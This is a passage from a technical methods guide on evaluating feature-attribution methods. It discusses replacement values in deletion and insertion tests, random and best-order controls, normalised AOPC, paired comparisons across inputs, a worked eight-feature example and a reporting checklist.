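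The replacement value is the most important setting and the hardest to choose. Picard and colleagues propose that a good value should remove the information the model was using and leave an image that still resembles the training data. They measure the first by how far the logits fall and the second by the distance between the resulting image and the most similar training image, measured inside the network. Among the usual choices, such as noise, a constant colour or a local average, the values that removed more information also produced images less like the training data.

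This affects top-first and bottom-first tests differently. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of an insertion score comes from images far from the training data, because the test starts with an image that is entirely filler. Most of a deletion score comes from the early steps, while the image still looks fairly normal. The researchers think insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the image closer to the training data, which would explain why it ranks methods similarly for different replacement values.

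SRG equals insertion minus deletion, so its rankings also depend on the replacement value. When Picard and colleagues ran SRG with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods, the rankings changed about as much as they did for deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues found SRG more stable because none of the replacement values in that study removed much information. The two teams also compared different sets of methods, so it's hard to say how stable SRG is in general, but the choice of replacement value still seems to matter.

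The teams also disagree about whether to fill gaps with a diffusion model. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion kept the network more confident in the original class than any other filler they tried, and they treat high confidence as a sign of reliable test images. Picard and colleagues object with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. High confidence can therefore mean that the image looks natural or that the generator has restored the evidence.

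Picard and colleagues prefer a filler made for each network. They optimise an image until it produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, and report that it balances the two criteria better than the fixed values do. This method requires access to the network's internals, and the optimiser may not find the best image.

No replacement value is clearly right, so a protocol should name a main one in advance and repeat the test with a second of a different type, such as a generated filler if the first is a constant colour. If the winning method changes, the paper should report the change rather than average the two results.

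An attribution method may use a replacement value, and it gains an advantage if that value matches the test's. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Blücher and colleagues measured an SRG of 0.47 for Shapley values computed with the same filler and 0.40 for those computed with the average colour. The mismatched version still beat the next best method, which scored 0.35, but a difference of 0.07 could decide a closer comparison. Methods that accept a baseline should use the test's replacement value in at least one version of the results.

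### Add three controls

A random removal order shows how much of a score any removal would produce and how much a good method could improve on it. Let $R$ be the average probability of the original class during random removal. Top-first removal can lower this average by at most $R$, since a probability can't fall below zero, and bottom-first removal can raise it by at most $1-R$. If $R$ is 0.8 because the filler hardly disturbs the model, even a perfect ranking can beat random by only 0.2 in the bottom-first test. Blücher and colleagues found that the higher $R$ was, the further apart the methods were in top-first removal and the closer together in bottom-first removal.

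The second control keeps a signed method's absolute scores but randomly shuffles the signs across features. The gap in performance between the real and shuffled versions shows how much the signs contribute. If there is no gap in the support test, the signs carry no useful information about which features support the output, even if the absolute scores are excellent.

The third control is the best order found by search, which shows how much better a ranking could do. Each of the three tests needs its own search, because the order that produces the largest drop usually scores poorly on cumulative change. The beam search that Zhou and Shah used on film reviews can be adapted to all three.

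The searched order serves as a limit, not a competing method, but some attribution methods come close to searching for the best order themselves. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce the image rankings that do best on deletion and insertion, using a smooth approximation of the ranking during training because sorting has no useful gradient. Such a method should do well on deletion by design, so the comparison should include at least one metric that it wasn't trained on.

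### Reading AOPC against its limits

Normalized AOPC, from Edin and colleagues, uses searched orders to rescale a score. They search for the order with the highest AOPC on an input and for the order with the lowest, and then compute

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The protocol should rescale each faithfulness score so that the best possible feature order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Edin and colleagues show why rescaling is needed with two linear models that both output 1. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Before rescaling, the correct attribution gets 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies on fewer features. After rescaling, it gets 1 on both.

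In real language models, the limits differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be very good for the first and poor for the second.

Rescaling matters less when all the methods explain the same model. The methods share the same limits on any single input, so rescaling can't change which one scores best there. It can change the ranking only when scores are averaged over inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after rescaling on five datasets. For top-first removal, the rank correlation was 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods and 0.25 to 0.93 for models.

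The limits cover every possible order, so they are valid for both signed and magnitude orders. They suit signed order better, though, because AOPC measures a drop and magnitude order isn't meant to produce the largest drop. In the eight-feature model, with all eight features removed, signed order gets a normalised score of 1, a random order averages 0.50, and the correct magnitude order gets 0.43. Reading the 0.43 as a measure of faithfulness would imply that the correct magnitude order is less faithful than a random one.

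A fair protocol should normalise each test by its own limits. For influence, this means searching for the orders with the highest and lowest AUPD. The correct magnitude order then scores 1 in an additive model with an unbounded output. Plain CPD can't be normalised this way for a full run on such a model, because every order gives the same total and the formula would divide by zero.

Computing AOPC takes one model run per feature, while the search takes about $BN^2$ runs for $N$ features and a beam that keeps $B$ partial orders. With a beam of 5 and a fairly small language model, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute for a text of 100 features and 10 minutes for one of 512 tokens. On one dataset of news articles, the limits didn't stop changing until the beam reached 1,000. Even at a beam of 5, one of the hospital records with 1,536 readings would take roughly 12 million runs, so an evaluator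 would have to group the readings into blocks first or search only a small sample of records.

### Compare methods on the same inputs

Averages and standard deviations for each method can hide a consistent difference between methods. Suppose method A scores 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on three inputs and method B scores 0.25, 0.46 and 0.64. The averages are 0.50 and 0.45, and both methods' scores vary by about 0.2 between inputs, so the two look about the same. But A scores 0.04 to 0.06 higher than B on every input.

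A protocol should compute the difference between two methods' scores on every input and report the average difference with a confidence interval, for example by resampling the inputs many times. If one patient contributes several records, the resampling should draw patients rather than records.

In the *TimeSliver* results, for example, the rise of 0.26 on sleep recordings has a standard deviation of 0.19, and the rise of 0.17 for integrated gradients has one of 0.20. Readers can't tell from these figures whether TimeSliver was better nearly every time or only on average. Retraining the model with different random seeds would also show whether the result depends on one particular network.

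The differences on individual inputs are also worth plotting. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that averaging a medical risk factor's effect across people mixes how strong the effect is with how common it is. It instead plots one dot per person, which reveals factors that have large effects on few people. Similarly, plotting the differences between two attribution methods could reveal that one wins only on inputs with strong opposing features.

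### The protocol applied to eight features

This example compares three methods on the additive model with effects of +5, −5, +4, −4 and four effects of +1. The signed method returns these effects, and the unsigned method returns their absolute values. The third method is a mask trained to lower the output, but it marks only the four weak features. Its developers also present it as a measure of importance, so it is evaluated in both the support test and the influence test.

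Each test removes up to four features and averages over ties. Like AOPC, the support and opposition scores include the starting point, before any feature is removed, in the average.

| Entry | Support | Opposition | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed method, signed order | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Signed method, magnitude order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Unsigned method | not entered | not entered | 9.5 |
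| Unsigned method with measured signs | 7.0 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Mask | 2.0 | not entered | 2.0 |
| Random order | 1.0 | −1.0 | 5.5 |
| Signed method, shuffled signs | 0.2 | −0.6 | 9.5 |
| Best order | 7.0 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

The signed and unsigned methods tie on influence, as expected, because both identify the same strong features. Only the signed method provides enough information by itself to answer the other two questions. Shuffling its signs lowers its support score from 7.0 to 0.2, so nearly all of that score depends on correct signs.

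With measured signs, the unsigned method reaches the same scores, but leave-one-out alone would also get 7.0 and 6.4. The mask, which beat the correct magnitude order 4 to 0 on net change, now scores well below random on influence. It still scores slightly above random on support, which is fair because the features it marks do support the output.

### A reporting checklist

- The question (support, opposition or influence) and the intended user.
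- The network, class and output scale, for both the attributions and the test.
- Everything done to the scores before ranking, including absolute values, channel sums, scaling and ReLU.
- The removal order, features per step, stopping point and treatment of ties.
- The test's replacement value, each method's own baseline, and results with a second replacement value.
- Signed and magnitude results for every signed method, and the source of any added signs.
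- Results for a random order, shuffled signs and a searched best order, with the beam size.
- Net change next to any cumulative change.
- The number of inputs, and the average difference between methods on the same inputs with a confidence interval.
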